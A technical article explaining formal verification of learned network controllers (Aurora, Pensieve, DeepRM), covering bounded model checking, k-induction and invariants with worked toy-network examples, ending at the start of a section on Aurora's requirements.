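# Formal verification of learned network controllers: Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM

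## Three learned controllers and why they were checked

Formal verification uses automated mathematical reasoning to establish whether a system always meets a stated requirement. Since 2019 researchers have applied it to neural networks that learned by trial and error in simulation to run some part of a computer network. Three of these learned controllers recur throughout the work. Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet. Pensieve picks the bitrate, and so the picture quality, of the next few seconds of video that a player downloads. DeepRM chooses which waiting job a computing cluster starts next, or leaves them all waiting.

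Engineers had long handled these tasks with hand-written rules. Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treated packing jobs with several resource demands as a learning problem, with DeepRM as their example. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, reported average gains of 12% to 25% over the best existing method, on scores that combine picture quality, stalls and smoothness. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019) built Aurora in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*. They gave the example of CUBIC, the fixed rule Linux uses by default for congestion control, which cuts its sending rate at any packet loss, even when the cause is not congestion but, say, a phone moving between base stations. A learned policy can tell the two kinds of loss apart because only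 congestion losses grow with the sending rate.

### How the controllers learn

All three came out of reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, interacts with its environment in steps. At step *t* the agent receives a state *sₜ*, takes an action *aₜ*, and then receives a number, the reward *rₜ*, that scores the outcome. The policy, written π, is the rule that maps each state to an action. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected sum of discounted rewards as large as possible:

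*R* = E[ Σ γᵗ · *rₜ* ], with 0 ≤ γ < 1

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, while at γ = 0.5, a reward only ten steps away keeps about a thousandth. Delayed effects matter here because a sender that transmits too fast first fills the buffers along the path and only later loses packets. When Jay and colleagues set γ to zero, training failed to produce a useful policy.

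The state contains only what the agent can measure, usually over a sliding window of its recent past. Aurora's state includes recent delay and loss measurements, but not the link's capacity or the number of competing senders. Training gives the agent a reward but not the correct action, so a policy can earn a high average reward and still choose badly in states that were rare in training.

In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. A feedforward network passes numbers through layers of neurons in one direction, from input to output. Each neuron in the middle ("hidden") layers multiplies the incoming values by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The usual one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021),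 in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, use a toy network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two hidden layers of two neurons each:

- *a* = ReLU(*x* + 2*y* + 1) and *b* = ReLU(−5*x* + *y* + 2)
- *c* = ReLU(−2*a* + *b* + 1) and *d* = ReLU(3*a* + *b* − 3)
- output = *c* − 2*d*

With *x* = *y* = 1, the first layer gives *a* = 4 and *b* = 0, the second gives *c* = 0 and *d* = 9, and the output is −18. Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM do the same kind of arithmetic on a larger scale. Aurora has a single output, whose sign determines whether the sending rate should rise or fall. Pensieve and DeepRM have one output neuron per option. Such networks often produce probabilities, and training draws actions at random from them. But Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) note in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* that deployed controllers commonly take the option with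 the highest value. A policy used this way is a fixed formula once training stops.

### The gap between training and use

A trained network is a fixed formula, but it can still be unreadable. *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) points out that hand-written software also has bugs, but programmers can limit them through code reviews, refactoring and modular design. Those methods don't work on a network's table of weights.

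The more specific worry is that the controllers learn in simulators that are simpler than real networks. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora in a simulator of a few hundred lines of Python, with a single sender on links of fixed capacity between 1.2 and 6 megabits per second. The Internet has far faster links, and their capacity can change from one second to the next. Mao and colleagues trained Pensieve in a simulator that gets through 100 hours of video downloads in ten minutes because it models whole video segments and ignores individual packets.

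In tests, both controllers performed fairly well outside their training conditions. Aurora used nearly all the capacity of emulated links of up to 128 megabits per second, more than twenty times as fast as any link in its training. Pensieve beat the existing methods on broadband and mobile networks even after training on synthetic data alone. But Aurora did poorly on links with a delay of one millisecond, a problem that tests starting at ten milliseconds might have missed. Its training delays started at 50 milliseconds, and the emulator processed real packets, which added about a millisecond of noise that the simulator did not have.

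Learning theory usually guarantees, roughly, that good performance on the training data carries over to new data from the same source. Eliyahu and colleagues argue that learned network controllers break this condition by design. A controller such as Aurora learns in one Markov decision process (a full description of an environment, including how likely each next state is after each action) and then has to work in another. When the two differ significantly, no guarantee of generalisation applies. Training on the live network reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it, because routes change and new traffic sources appear after training ends.

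Jay and colleagues, who designed Aurora, wrote that guarantees about a policy outside its training domain would be valuable for adoption. They also suggested detecting unfamiliar conditions and handing control back to a conventional protocol, or continuing to retrain the policy as conditions change. Either might limit the damage, but neither tells an operator beforehand what the policy will do in a given situation. Verification can do this, at least for situations that someone can describe. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) still gives rare conditions and shifts in the data as reasons why learned policies may behave unsafely.

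### Queries and their two answers

A verification query consists of a trained network *N*, a condition *P* on its input, and a condition *Q* on its output. The solver looks for an input *x* for which *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*N*(*x*)) both hold. *P* describes a situation, and *Q* is normally the negation of the requirement, so it describes unwanted behaviour in that situation. If such an input exists, the answer is SAT ("satisfiable"), and the solver returns the input as a counterexample to the requirement. If none exists, the answer is UNSAT, and the requirement holds for every input that meets *P*.

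If the toy network's output is required to be always positive, *P* places no restriction on the inputs and *Q* is "the output is zero or less". The answer is SAT, and *x* = *y* = 1, which gives an output of −18, is a counterexample.

A different requirement is that the output is negative whenever both inputs lie between 1 and 2. *P* is that range, and *Q* is "the output is zero or more". Over this range, *a* lies between 4 and 7. The sum inside *b* is at most −5 + 2 + 2 = −1, so *b* is always 0. The sum inside *c* is at most −8 + 0 + 1 = −7, so *c* is also always 0. Then *d* = 3*a* − 3, which lies between 9 and 18, and the output lies between −36 and −18. No input in the range can produce zero or more, so the answer is UNSAT.

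Those few lines of arithmetic settle the question for infinitely many inputs. A tester could try a million points in the same square, find every output negative, and still not be certain about the points in between. For Kazak and colleagues, the main distinction between verification and testing or simulation is that one query can give a guarantee over an infinite set of inputs, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. Testing, however, can run the whole system in a real or emulated network, whereas a query represents the controller's environment only through the conditions written into it. If *P* admits a state that no real network can produce, the solver may well return that state.

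The example was easy because the range was so narrow that the ReLUs *b* and *c* always gave zero, while *a* and *d* always passed their sums through. Over a wider range, a neuron may do either, depending on the input, and the solver may have to consider both cases. With *n* neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 20 neurons that is about a million, for 48 about 280 trillion, and for 384 a number with 116 digits. Solvers rule out most combinations by working out ranges as above, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Controllers also act repeatedly, and a query about several decisions in a row needs several linked copies of the network, which multiplies *n*.

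### Why network controllers suited the method

Size therefore decided which learned systems anyone could verify. Eliyahu and colleagues put the limit of the solvers of 2021 at tens of thousands of neurons. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered industrial networks with millions of parameters out of reach. Learned controllers for computer systems sat far below either mark, as a selection from the count by Eliyahu and colleagues shows:

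| System | Task | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRM | allocating cluster resources | 20 |
| Aurora | congestion control | 48 |
| Decima | scheduling jobs on Spark clusters | 48 |
| Pensieve | choosing video bitrate | 384 |
| NeuroCuts | classifying packets | 1,024 |
| AuTO | optimising traffic | 1,200 |
| NEO | optimising database queries | about 1,500 |

Aurora's total of 48 hidden neurons matches the design that Jay and colleagues describe, which has hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. Amir and colleagues instead describe the network they checked as having a single hidden layer of 48 neurons.

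Eliyahu and colleagues presume, plausibly, that the networks are small because networking experts had already worked out useful input features by hand. A vision network, by contrast, needs many layers to extract useful features from raw pixels. Aurora receives 30 numbers and Pensieve receives 25 in its usual configuration, each a quantity an engineer would recognise, such as a download time or the seconds of video left in the buffer. DeepRM fits this explanation less well because its input is an image-like grid of resource slots.

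Meaningful inputs also make it possible to write requirements down. For Aurora, "no packets are being lost and delay is close to its minimum" translates directly into bounds on the inputs, and "do not slow down" into a bound on the output. A scheduler's free memory and idle processors can be bounded in the same way. Such a requirement applies to every state that fits the description, however far it is from anything in the training data. Nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixel values, so much verification of vision networks uses a narrower check of whether slightly changing one picture can change its label.

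Someone still has to know the right action, which is difficult in reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, labelled examples supply the expected answer. Zangooei and colleagues stress that a controller's designers have no such ground truth, because the best action in a given state is unknown before training and finding it is the purpose of training. The verification studies of 2019 and 2021 avoided this problem by choosing situations in which hardly anyone would dispute the right action, such as an excellent connection or a full cluster. Violations in these situations are hard to dismiss, but this approach leaves out the many less extreme situations where good engineers might disagree.

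### Four tools, 2019 to 2026

Kazak and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Stanford presented the first tool, Verily, at a workshop in August 2019. To their knowledge, it was the first formal verification framework for deep reinforcement learning. They applied it to Pensieve, DeepRM and Custard, a congestion controller by the researchers who later published Aurora. Verily's successor, whiRL, appeared at the networking conference SIGCOMM in August 2021 and was applied to Aurora instead of Custard. Both tools search for violations within a limited number of decisions. Amir and colleagues then published whiRL 2.0 at the verification conference FMCAD the same year, adding proofs that cover runs of any length. All three tools use Marabou, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver for neural networks. SMT solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can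 all hold at once. Michael Schapira co-wrote all three papers and the Aurora paper, so one of the people checking Aurora had helped design it.

Zangooei and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo and Leibniz University Hannover, published the fourth tool, diffRL, in June 2026. It compares two copies of the same policy on related inputs, so one requirement can cover a wide range of states. It uses Marabou and two other types of solver. The team applied it to Pensieve, Aurora and CMARS (a controller for wireless networks), but not to DeepRM.

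## From a requirement to a solver query

The queries described so far cover a single decision, but many requirements concern a series of decisions. For example, a sender on an idle link can hold its rate steady for a moment without harm, but it wastes the link if it never speeds up. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* lists Marabou and most other neural network verifiers as step-wise tools, which analyse one evaluation of a network at a time. To check a series of decisions with such a tool, an engineer has to specify how each decision affects the next input and then encode the whole run as one larger network. Eliyahu and colleagues developed this translation for whiRL, and Amir and colleagues built whiRL 2.0 on it.

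### States, transitions and requirements

Model checking is the branch of verification that deals with how a system behaves over time. It treats the system as a graph whose points are states, with an arrow from each state to every state that may come next. A user of whiRL supplies four things besides the network to describe this graph and the requirement.

The state space is the set of all inputs that the policy can receive. The user gives a lower and an upper bound for each input. Because most inputs can take any value between their bounds, the number of states is usually infinite.

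The user also writes a condition *I*(*s*) that is true for the initial states, where a run may begin. These depend on the requirement. For Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues made every state initial, because routes change and other senders come and go, so a congestion controller may have to start from any situation. A Pensieve run begins just after the player has downloaded the first piece of a video.

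The transition relation *T*(*s*, *s*′) is true if state *s*′ may follow state *s*, given the action that the policy takes in *s* and the environment's reaction. One state normally has many possible successors because the action alone does not determine the reaction. The sliding window determines much of *T*. Aurora's state holds ten sets of three measurements. After each decision, the oldest set drops out, the other nine shift by one place, and a new set comes in. So 27 of the 30 numbers in *s*′ are copied from *s*, which greatly reduces the number of states that the solver has to search.

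The last item is the requirement, written as a condition on individual states. For a safety property, the user defines the bad states, *B*(*s*), and for a liveness property, the good states, *G*(*s*). Either condition can include the policy's action as well as its input, because the policy is a fixed formula that determines the action from the state.

Most requirements on network controllers are conditional, and the condition goes into *B* or *G*. Take the requirement that a sender must eventually speed up if its link stays free of loss and delay. A state is "not good" if all its measurements show such a link and the policy does not raise the rate. Every other state is good, including those in which the link is congested. In a run with no good states, the link therefore stays free of loss and delay and the sender never speeds up. *T* does not have to keep the link in that condition, because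 any run in which the link becomes congested contains a good state, and the search excludes such runs.

whiRL accepts only linear or piecewise-linear constraints in these conditions, joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", because almost all neural network verifiers have the same restriction. This can be awkward. Pensieve's state contains both the download time and the throughput of each recent piece of video, and each of these depends on the other through a division. Eliyahu and colleagues got round the problem by fixing one of the two in their queries.

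### Three formulas

On a finite graph, standard search algorithms can find every reachable bad state, in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the graph. A controller's graph is usually infinite or far too large for this. Bounded model checking therefore considers only runs of *k* states, *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, with one decision of the policy in each. In the formulas below, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A safety property fails within *k* decisions if there are states *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ for which

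*I*(*s*₁) ∧ *T*(*s*₁, *s*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ [*B*(*s*₁) ∨ … ∨ *B*(*s*ₖ)]

The run starts in an initial state, each state may follow the one before, and at least one of them is bad.

Liveness is harder to express because only an endless run can break it. After any finite number of decisions, the good state might still be about to arrive. A finite query can nevertheless describe an endless run if the run goes round in a loop:

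*I*(*s*₁) ∧ *T*(*s*₁, *s*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ ¬*G*(*s*₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬*G*(*s*ₖ) ∧ [*s*ₖ = *s*₁ ∨ … ∨ *s*ₖ = *s*ₖ₋₁]

If no state in a run is good and the last state is identical to an earlier one, the run can repeat the steps between them for ever without reaching a good state. The policy can take the same actions each time, and the environment can react in the same way. With a sliding window, a state that follows itself must contain the same measurements in every position of the window, and a loop of two states must alternate between two sets of measurements.

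Some systems can never return to an earlier state. Pensieve's input includes the number of video pieces still to come, which falls by one with every decision, so the loop formula could never find a violation. For such cases Eliyahu and colleagues use bounded liveness:

*I*(*s*₁) ∧ *T*(*s*₁, *s*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ ¬*G*(*s*ₗ) ∧ … ∧ ¬*G*(*s*ₖ)

Here the run must contain no good state from position *l* to position *k*, but it need not loop. With *l* = 1 this condition covers the whole run, while a larger *l* allows the policy a few decisions before its behaviour counts.

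The name "bounded liveness" is slightly misleading, because such a requirement can also be classed as a safety property. Bourke (2023), in *SMT-based Model Checking of Transition Systems*, classes the requirement that a heating system bring the temperature above 10 within five minutes as safety because it sets a deadline. Eliyahu and colleagues define safety more narrowly, as the absence of any single bad state, and so treat bounded liveness as a separate category. The label matters less than the fact that a finite run is enough to break the requirement.

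### A three-copy query by hand

whiRL turns a formula into a query Marabou can solve by placing *k* copies of the policy side by side and treating them as one network. The first copy receives *s*₁, the second *s*₂, and so on. The input condition *P* contains *I* and the links *T* between successive copies, and the output condition *Q* describes the unwanted outcome.

Eliyahu and colleagues demonstrate this with the toy network from the previous section. Its neurons *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the same as before, but the inputs are now *x*₁ and *x*₂ and the output is *y*:

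- *a* = ReLU(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 1) and *b* = ReLU(−5*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2)
- *c* = ReLU(−2*a* + *b* + 1) and *d* = ReLU(3*a* + *b* − 3)
- *y* = *c* − 2*d*

Both inputs always lie between −1 and 1, and a run may start anywhere in that range. When the output is positive, the environment raises each input by at most ½. Otherwise, it lowers each by at most ½. The requirement is that the output always stays below 10, and *k* is 3.

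Since each copy has two inputs, the large network has six. The first copy turns *x*₁ and *x*₂ into *y*₁, the second turns *x*₃ and *x*₄ into *y*₂, and the third turns *x*₅ and *x*₆ into *y*₃. The condition *P* then consists of these constraints:

- −1 ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ 1 for each of the six inputs
- if *y*₁ > 0, then *x*₁ ≤ *x*₃ ≤ *x*₁ + ½ and *x*₂ ≤ *x*₄ ≤ *x*₂ + ½
- if *y*₁ ≤ 0, then *x*₁ − ½ ≤ *x*₃ ≤ *x*₁ and *x*₂ − ½ ≤ *x*₄ ≤ *x*₂
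- if *y*₂ > 0, then *x*₃ ≤ *x*₅ ≤ *x*₃ + ½ and *x*₄ ≤ *x*₆ ≤ *x*₄ + ½
- if *y*₂ ≤ 0, then *x*₃ − ½ ≤ *x*₅ ≤ *x*₃ and *x*₄ − ½ ≤ *x*₆ ≤ *x*₄

*Q* is "*y*₁ ≥ 10 or *y*₂ ≥ 10 or *y*₃ ≥ 10". Successive values of the same input are two indices apart, but the formula printed in the whiRL paper connects each *x*ᵢ to *x*ᵢ₊₁, which would link the two inputs of a single state. It also gives the upper bound as *i* instead of 1. Both are notation errors, since the accompanying text describes the constraints listed here. *P* also refers to outputs, although it is nominally a condition on the input. Marabou allows this, and the method requires it because the next state depends on the last action.

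A little algebra settles the query. If *c* is zero, the output cannot be positive, because *d* is never negative. If *c* is above zero, it equals −2*a* + *b* + 1. Since *d* is never negative, 2*d* is at least as large as *d*, and *d* is at least 3*a* + *b* − 3. Therefore

*y* = *c* − 2*d* ≤ *c* − *d* ≤ (−2*a* + *b* + 1) − (3*a* + *b* − 3) = 4 − 5*a* ≤ 4

The output never exceeds 4, so no copy can reach 10. The answer is therefore UNSAT for every *k*, including *k* = 3.

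The stricter requirement that the output stays below 3 fails. At *x*₁ = −0.4 and *x*₂ = −1, the sum inside *a* is −1.4, so *a* is 0. Then *b* is 3, *c* is 4, *d* is 0 and the output is 4. One copy is enough to find this counterexample, so the solver returns SAT at *k* = 1.

### What each answer proves

If *T* describes the environment exactly, a SAT answer is a real violation, and the solver returns the whole run that leads to it. *T* is exact by definition for the toy network, but nobody can write down precisely how loss and delay in a real network will react to a change in the sending rate. In such cases, Eliyahu and colleagues over-approximate the environment, which means that *T* may allow transitions that never happen but must include every transition that can.

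An UNSAT result is still valid under this rule because the extra transitions only add runs to the search. If no run in this larger set violates the requirement, no real run does. A SAT result is less certain because the solver may have used a transition that the real system can never make, which would make the counterexample spurious. For instance, the shift of Aurora's window determines 27 numbers of the next state but does not by itself restrict the three new ones, so a query with no further constraints would allow a link on which delay falls as the sender floods it.

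The toy network can also produce a spurious counterexample. Suppose its output must eventually drop to zero or below, so the good states are those with *y* ≤ 0. At (−½, −½) the output is 3. The rule "raise both inputs by at most ½" permits a rise of zero, so this state may follow itself, and the loop formula is SAT at *k* = 2. If the real environment always raised both inputs by the full ½, this loop could not occur, and the solver's answer would be correct for the rule but not for the real environment.

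It is worse if *T* leaves out something the environment can do, because an UNSAT answer may then be wrong and nothing in the answer reveals it. A model that is only close to reality carries the same risk. *BernBRS* (2026), which analyses five falls recorded in a simulator, replaces each step of the simulator with a linear formula. In four of the falls, the resulting path stayed very close to the recorded states, but in the fifth it strayed by up to 1.6 times the half-width of the narrower of the two boxes of states under study.

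whiRL 2.0 also over-approximates on purpose, to save work. With its abstraction feature, a user can mark inputs that seem irrelevant to a requirement, and the tool then lets them take any value. If the answer is UNSAT, the requirement holds and those inputs did not matter to it. Amir and colleagues give the example of a requirement that holds whatever the five oldest sets of measurements in Aurora's window contain. If the answer is SAT and the counterexample turns out to be spurious, whiRL 2.0 falls back on the original query.

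An UNSAT result is also limited to runs of *k* decisions, regardless of *T*. If the toy network must start at (−1, −1), its first output is 1, so a one-copy query for an output of 3 or more is UNSAT. With two copies the query is SAT, because the inputs can rise to (−½, −½), where the output is 3. For this reason, Amir and colleagues describe bounded model checking as a method that can find violations but cannot prove their absence. This holds in general, except when every state may be initial. Any reachable bad state is then also a possible starting state, so a safety query with *k* = 1 covers runs of any length.

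No such shortcut exists for the loop formula. In a variant of the toy, while the output is positive, the environment raises both inputs by more than zero and at most ½, except that an input which has reached 1 stays there. No state can recur while the output stays positive, because at least one input keeps rising, so the search for loops returns UNSAT at every *k*. Yet the environment can start at (−1, −1) and raise both inputs by ¼, then by ⅛, then by 1/16, and so on. The inputs approach (−½, −½) without reaching it, and the output climbs from 1 towards 3. The output never drops to zero, so the run breaks the requirement without repeating a state. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that bounded model checking cannot detect such violations, and leave them to future work.

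A system with finitely many states has no such runs, since an endless run must repeat a state. TU Graz's teaching material *Verifying Reachability Properties with k-induction* (2024) explains that this makes bounded model checking complete for safety properties if *k* is raised until every run of that length from an initial state repeats a state. It adds that this *k* can be very large. With continuous inputs, as in the toy example, it may not exist.

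### The cost of longer runs

Using *k* copies of a policy with *n* neurons raises the worst case from 2ⁿ combinations to 2ᵏⁿ. The toy network has four neurons, so one copy has 16 combinations and three copies have 4,096. The number of combinations has 145 digits for ten copies of Aurora's network and 925 digits for eight copies of Pensieve's.

Solvers never examine most of these combinations, but the growth in their number still limits how large a *k* solvers can handle. Eliyahu and colleagues recommend starting with a small *k* and raising it for as long as time allows. The sliding window helps because most of each copy's inputs repeat those of the previous copy. Tightening the bounds on the neurons, as whiRL 2.0 does, also helps.

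Longer runs are possible if the environment is simple enough. Because *BernBRS* uses a linear formula for each step of its simulator, it can feed the result of one decision into the next and merge all the steps into one deep network. For twenty decisions, this network has 40 activation layers and 3,360 units, but still only 17 inputs. The limitation is that the environment has just one possible reaction to each action. In whiRL, each copy has its own inputs because the environment may react in many ways.

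### Proofs for runs of any length

To get beyond a fixed number of decisions, whiRL 2.0 uses *k*-induction. The key step drops the condition that the run starts in an initial state. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000) developed methods of this type for finite state machines in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* and tested them on hardware designs.

For a safety property, the solver searches for a sequence of *k* successive states that starts in any state and ends in a bad one. If no such sequence exists, no run can reach a bad state in *k* or more states, because its last *k* states would form such a sequence. Ordinary bounded model checking can rule out shorter violations. The usual version also requires every state before the last to be free of violations. The proof remains valid because it only needs to exclude the first violation in a run, and the added constraint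 makes an UNSAT answer more likely.

For liveness, Amir and colleagues use this formula:

*T*(*s*₁, *s*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ ¬*G*(*s*₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬*G*(*s*ₖ)

If the answer is UNSAT, no *k* successive states are all "not good", wherever in a run they occur. The system therefore reaches a good state at least once every *k* steps for as long as it runs, even if it never stops.

Suppose the environment of the toy network raises both inputs by exactly ½ whenever the output is positive, again stopping at 1, and the good states are those with an output of zero or below. At *k* = 2 the answer is SAT, because the state (−1, −1) gives an output of 1 and the next state, (−½, −½), gives 3. At *k* = 3 the answer is UNSAT. If the first two outputs are positive, both inputs rise twice and end up at zero or higher from any starting point, which makes the neuron *a* at least 1. The third output then cannot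 be positive, because *y* ≤ 4 − 5*a* whenever the output is positive, so a positive output requires *a* to be below 0.8. At least one of every three successive outputs is therefore zero or below, however long the system runs.

The formula is the one for bounded liveness with *l* = 1, without *I*. When every state may be initial, as for Aurora, *I* excludes nothing and the two formulas are equivalent. An UNSAT answer to a bounded liveness query then proves the requirement for runs of any length. An UNSAT answer to the loop formula is much weaker, because it shows only that no violating loop fits into *k* states. A longer loop, or a run that never repeats, could still break the requirement.

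A SAT answer from *k*-induction does not prove that the requirement fails, because the sequence the solver returns may start in a state the system can never reach, or a good state may come directly after it. The only remedy is to try a larger *k*, which may not work. If the wait for a good state is always finite but can be arbitrarily long, the answer is SAT at every *k* even though the requirement holds.

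The loop formula and *k*-induction cannot give contradictory results if the network, *T* and *G* are the same. If there is a loop without a good state, a run can circle in it indefinitely, so for every *k* there are *k* successive states that are not good, and the *k*-induction query is always SAT. So if one study reports a loop and another reports a *k*-induction proof for what seems to be the same requirement, either the set-ups differ or one of the results is wrong.

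whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two approaches. At each *k* it runs a bounded model checking query to look for a violation, then a *k*-induction query to look for a proof. If neither settles the question, it raises *k* by one and tries again until it runs out of time.

In later work by an overlapping group, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) applied *k*-induction with Marabou to a controller that steers one spacecraft towards another to dock. Liveness here means that the craft eventually arrives, which may take many decisions. The standard way to prove this is to find a ranking function, a quantity that has a lower bound and falls by at least a fixed amount every few decisions. The fixed amount is essential. In the toy run that creeps towards (−½, −½), for example, the distance to (0, 0) shrinks at every step, but by less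 and less, so the run never reaches it.

The craft sometimes moves away from its target first, so Mandal and colleagues could not use distance alone as the ranking function. They instead checked whether either the distance or the speed falls by a fixed amount within *k* decisions. They divided the state space into 71 regions and obtained UNSAT in all of them, with *k* between 1 and 12 (median 3). This worked only after they had retrained the controller with a different reward and cut its two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20. With the original network, many regions produced counterexamples at every *k* they tried. The result shows that the craft will at some point start moving towards its target, but not that it will then keep getting closer. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) also reports that *k*-induction on a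 docking controller kept producing counterexamples in a cone-shaped region where the craft has to make elaborate manoeuvres.

### Invariants

Another way to cover runs of any length is to find an invariant, a condition that is true in every initial state and stays true after every transition. Amir and colleagues describe an invariant as a division of the state space into two parts, with all initial states in the first part, all bad states in the second, and no transition from the first to the second. With such a division, no run can reach a bad state, and confirming this requires checking only single transitions.

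The toy network has an invariant under its original rule, which moves each input by at most ½ per step. Suppose a run starts at (0, 0) and a state is bad if both inputs are ½ or more. The invariant is "at least one input is below ½", which is true at the start. When the output is zero or below, the inputs do not rise, so the invariant stays true. When the output is positive, *a* is below 0.8, so *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ is below −0.2. One step adds at most 1.5 to this sum, leaving it below 1.3. The sum is at least 1.5 in any bad state, so no step leads to one.

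In this example the requirement was its own invariant, but often someone has to find a stronger condition that every transition preserves. No algorithm can do this in all cases. whiRL 2.0 offers a partial solution, based on the fact that narrowing the range of the inputs or demanding a more extreme output can turn a SAT answer into UNSAT, but never the reverse. The user chooses which bound to vary, and the tool runs a binary search for the value at which the answer changes, with one solver query per step.

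On the toy network, such a search could look for the highest possible output. An output of 0 or more is possible, but 16 or more is not. Querying whether the output can be at least 8, the midpoint, gives UNSAT. The same query gives SAT for 4, then UNSAT for 6 and 5. After these four queries, the maximum is known to lie between 4 and 5, and further halving would bring the upper bound as close to 4 as the user wants.

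For Aurora, this search finds only bounds on single decisions, such as the largest cut in the sending rate that the policy can ever choose on a clear link. Any Aurora state may be initial, so the first part of the division must contain the entire state space, which leaves no states for the bad part. The bounds are invariants because they hold in every state, and therefore throughout every run, and finding them takes only one copy of the network. When a requirement fails, they show by how much. They also reduce the dependence on thresholds chosen in advance, such as how much delay still counts as "close to the minimum". Eliyahu and colleagues called their own choice of such constants fairly ad hoc, and had suggested invariant inference as a way to find the conditions under which a requirement holds.

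## Aurora on an uncongested link: failing to raise the sending rate

A computer that sends data over the Internet cannot look up the capacity of its path. It has to send faster and see whether packets start to arrive late or go missing. Traditional protocols do this by rule. *Fair-Aurora* (2026), a study of how learned senders share a link, describes the classical pattern as additive increase, multiplicative decrease. The sender raises its rate a little at a time while packets arrive normally and cuts it sharply when they go missing, so it speeds up on an idle link by design. A trained policy contains no such rule, so someone has to check whether it also speeds up on an idle link.

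### What Aurora measures and controls

Aurora works in short time steps. For each step it records three numbers about the packets it sent:

- The latency gradient is the speed at which the delay changes. A value of 0.01 means that the delay grows by 10 milliseconds every second.
- The latency ratio is the average delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far, so it is never below 1. On a path with a minimum delay of 50 milliseconds, a ratio of 1.01 means half a millisecond of extra waiting.
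- The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrived. It is 1 if everything arrives and 2 if half the packets go missing.

The 30 inputs are the latest ten sets of these three numbers. None of them has a unit, so idle links of one megabit per second and one gigabit per second give the policy the same inputs. This probably helps Aurora cope with links much faster than those it trained on, but it also means that the inputs don't include the policy's own sending rate.

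The network's single output, *a*, changes the current rate *x* according to a rule in the preprint of the Aurora paper, *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018):

- if *a* ≥ 0, the new rate is *x* · (1 + α*a*)
- if *a* < 0, the new rate is *x* / (1 − α*a*)

The constant α is 0.025, so an output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5% and an output of −1 divides it by 1.025. One of each leaves the rate unchanged. In training, as Zangooei and colleagues note, the output is the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed spread, and the sender draws its action from that distribution. The checks below use the output itself as the action.

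If the output stays at −*c*, the number of decisions needed to halve the rate is

*n* = ln 2 / ln(1 + α*c*)

For *c* = 1 this gives 28.07, so the rate drops below half at the 29th decision. Halving the rate takes 278 decisions with an output of −0.1 and four with an output of −10. With steps of 50 milliseconds, an output of −1 would halve the rate in about 1.5 seconds.

The reward in training was 10 · throughput − 1000 · latency − 2000 · loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. One more packet per second raises the reward as much as a 10-millisecond cut in latency, and two more offset an extra percentage point of loss. On an idle link with a capacity of 500 packets per second and a delay of 50 milliseconds, a sender at full speed receives a reward of 4,950 per step, while a sender at a tenth of that speed receives 450. The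 reward therefore favours speeding up, and a policy that fails to do so has learned behaviour its designers did not intend.

### The 2019 check of Custard

Kazak and colleagues examined Custard, and they cite the same 2018 preprint as its source. The preprint now describes Aurora, so Custard was almost certainly an earlier version of the same controller. Its inputs were different, though, because Custard's network received throughputs, loss rates and changes in latency, and also the sender's past rates and rewards.

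Kazak and colleagues asked whether Custard, as the only sender on a link, could stay forever at a rate far below the link's capacity. They looked for a state that leads back to itself. In such a state, the sending rate has been constant throughout the recorded history, packets arrive as fast as they are sent, none are lost, the delay is constant, and the neural network's output leaves the rate unchanged. If the link has spare capacity, the unchanged rate produces the same measurements as before. The neural network then receives the same input and gives the same output, so Custard never uses the rest of the link's capacity.

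The encoding was simple because a constant history has few free values. The query set all past observations equal to each other, the arrival rate equal to the sending rate, and the loss to zero. The rate could take any value from 0 to 10⁹ and the latency input any value from 0 to 100 milliseconds, and these two determined the reward input. The paper gives the rate in megabits per second, but bits per second seems more likely, which would make the limit one gigabit per second. The query did not include the link's capacity, since any constant rate is below the capacity of some link.

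Marabou found no such state, even when the arrival rate could differ slightly from the sending rate. Each query took about a minute. Kazak and colleagues give *k* = 2 for this check because they count states, but the loop consists of a single decision.

Their conclusion that the system was correct in this respect is too strong. The query ruled out a sender that stays in one state with an output of "no change", but not a loop through two or more different states. It also ignored every state in which the neural network's output is to lower the rate. If Custard had a minimum rate, it could have fallen to that rate and stayed there, with constant measurements, while the neural network kept outputting a decrease. The query would have missed this case because the output is not "no change".

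### Two requirements and two verdicts

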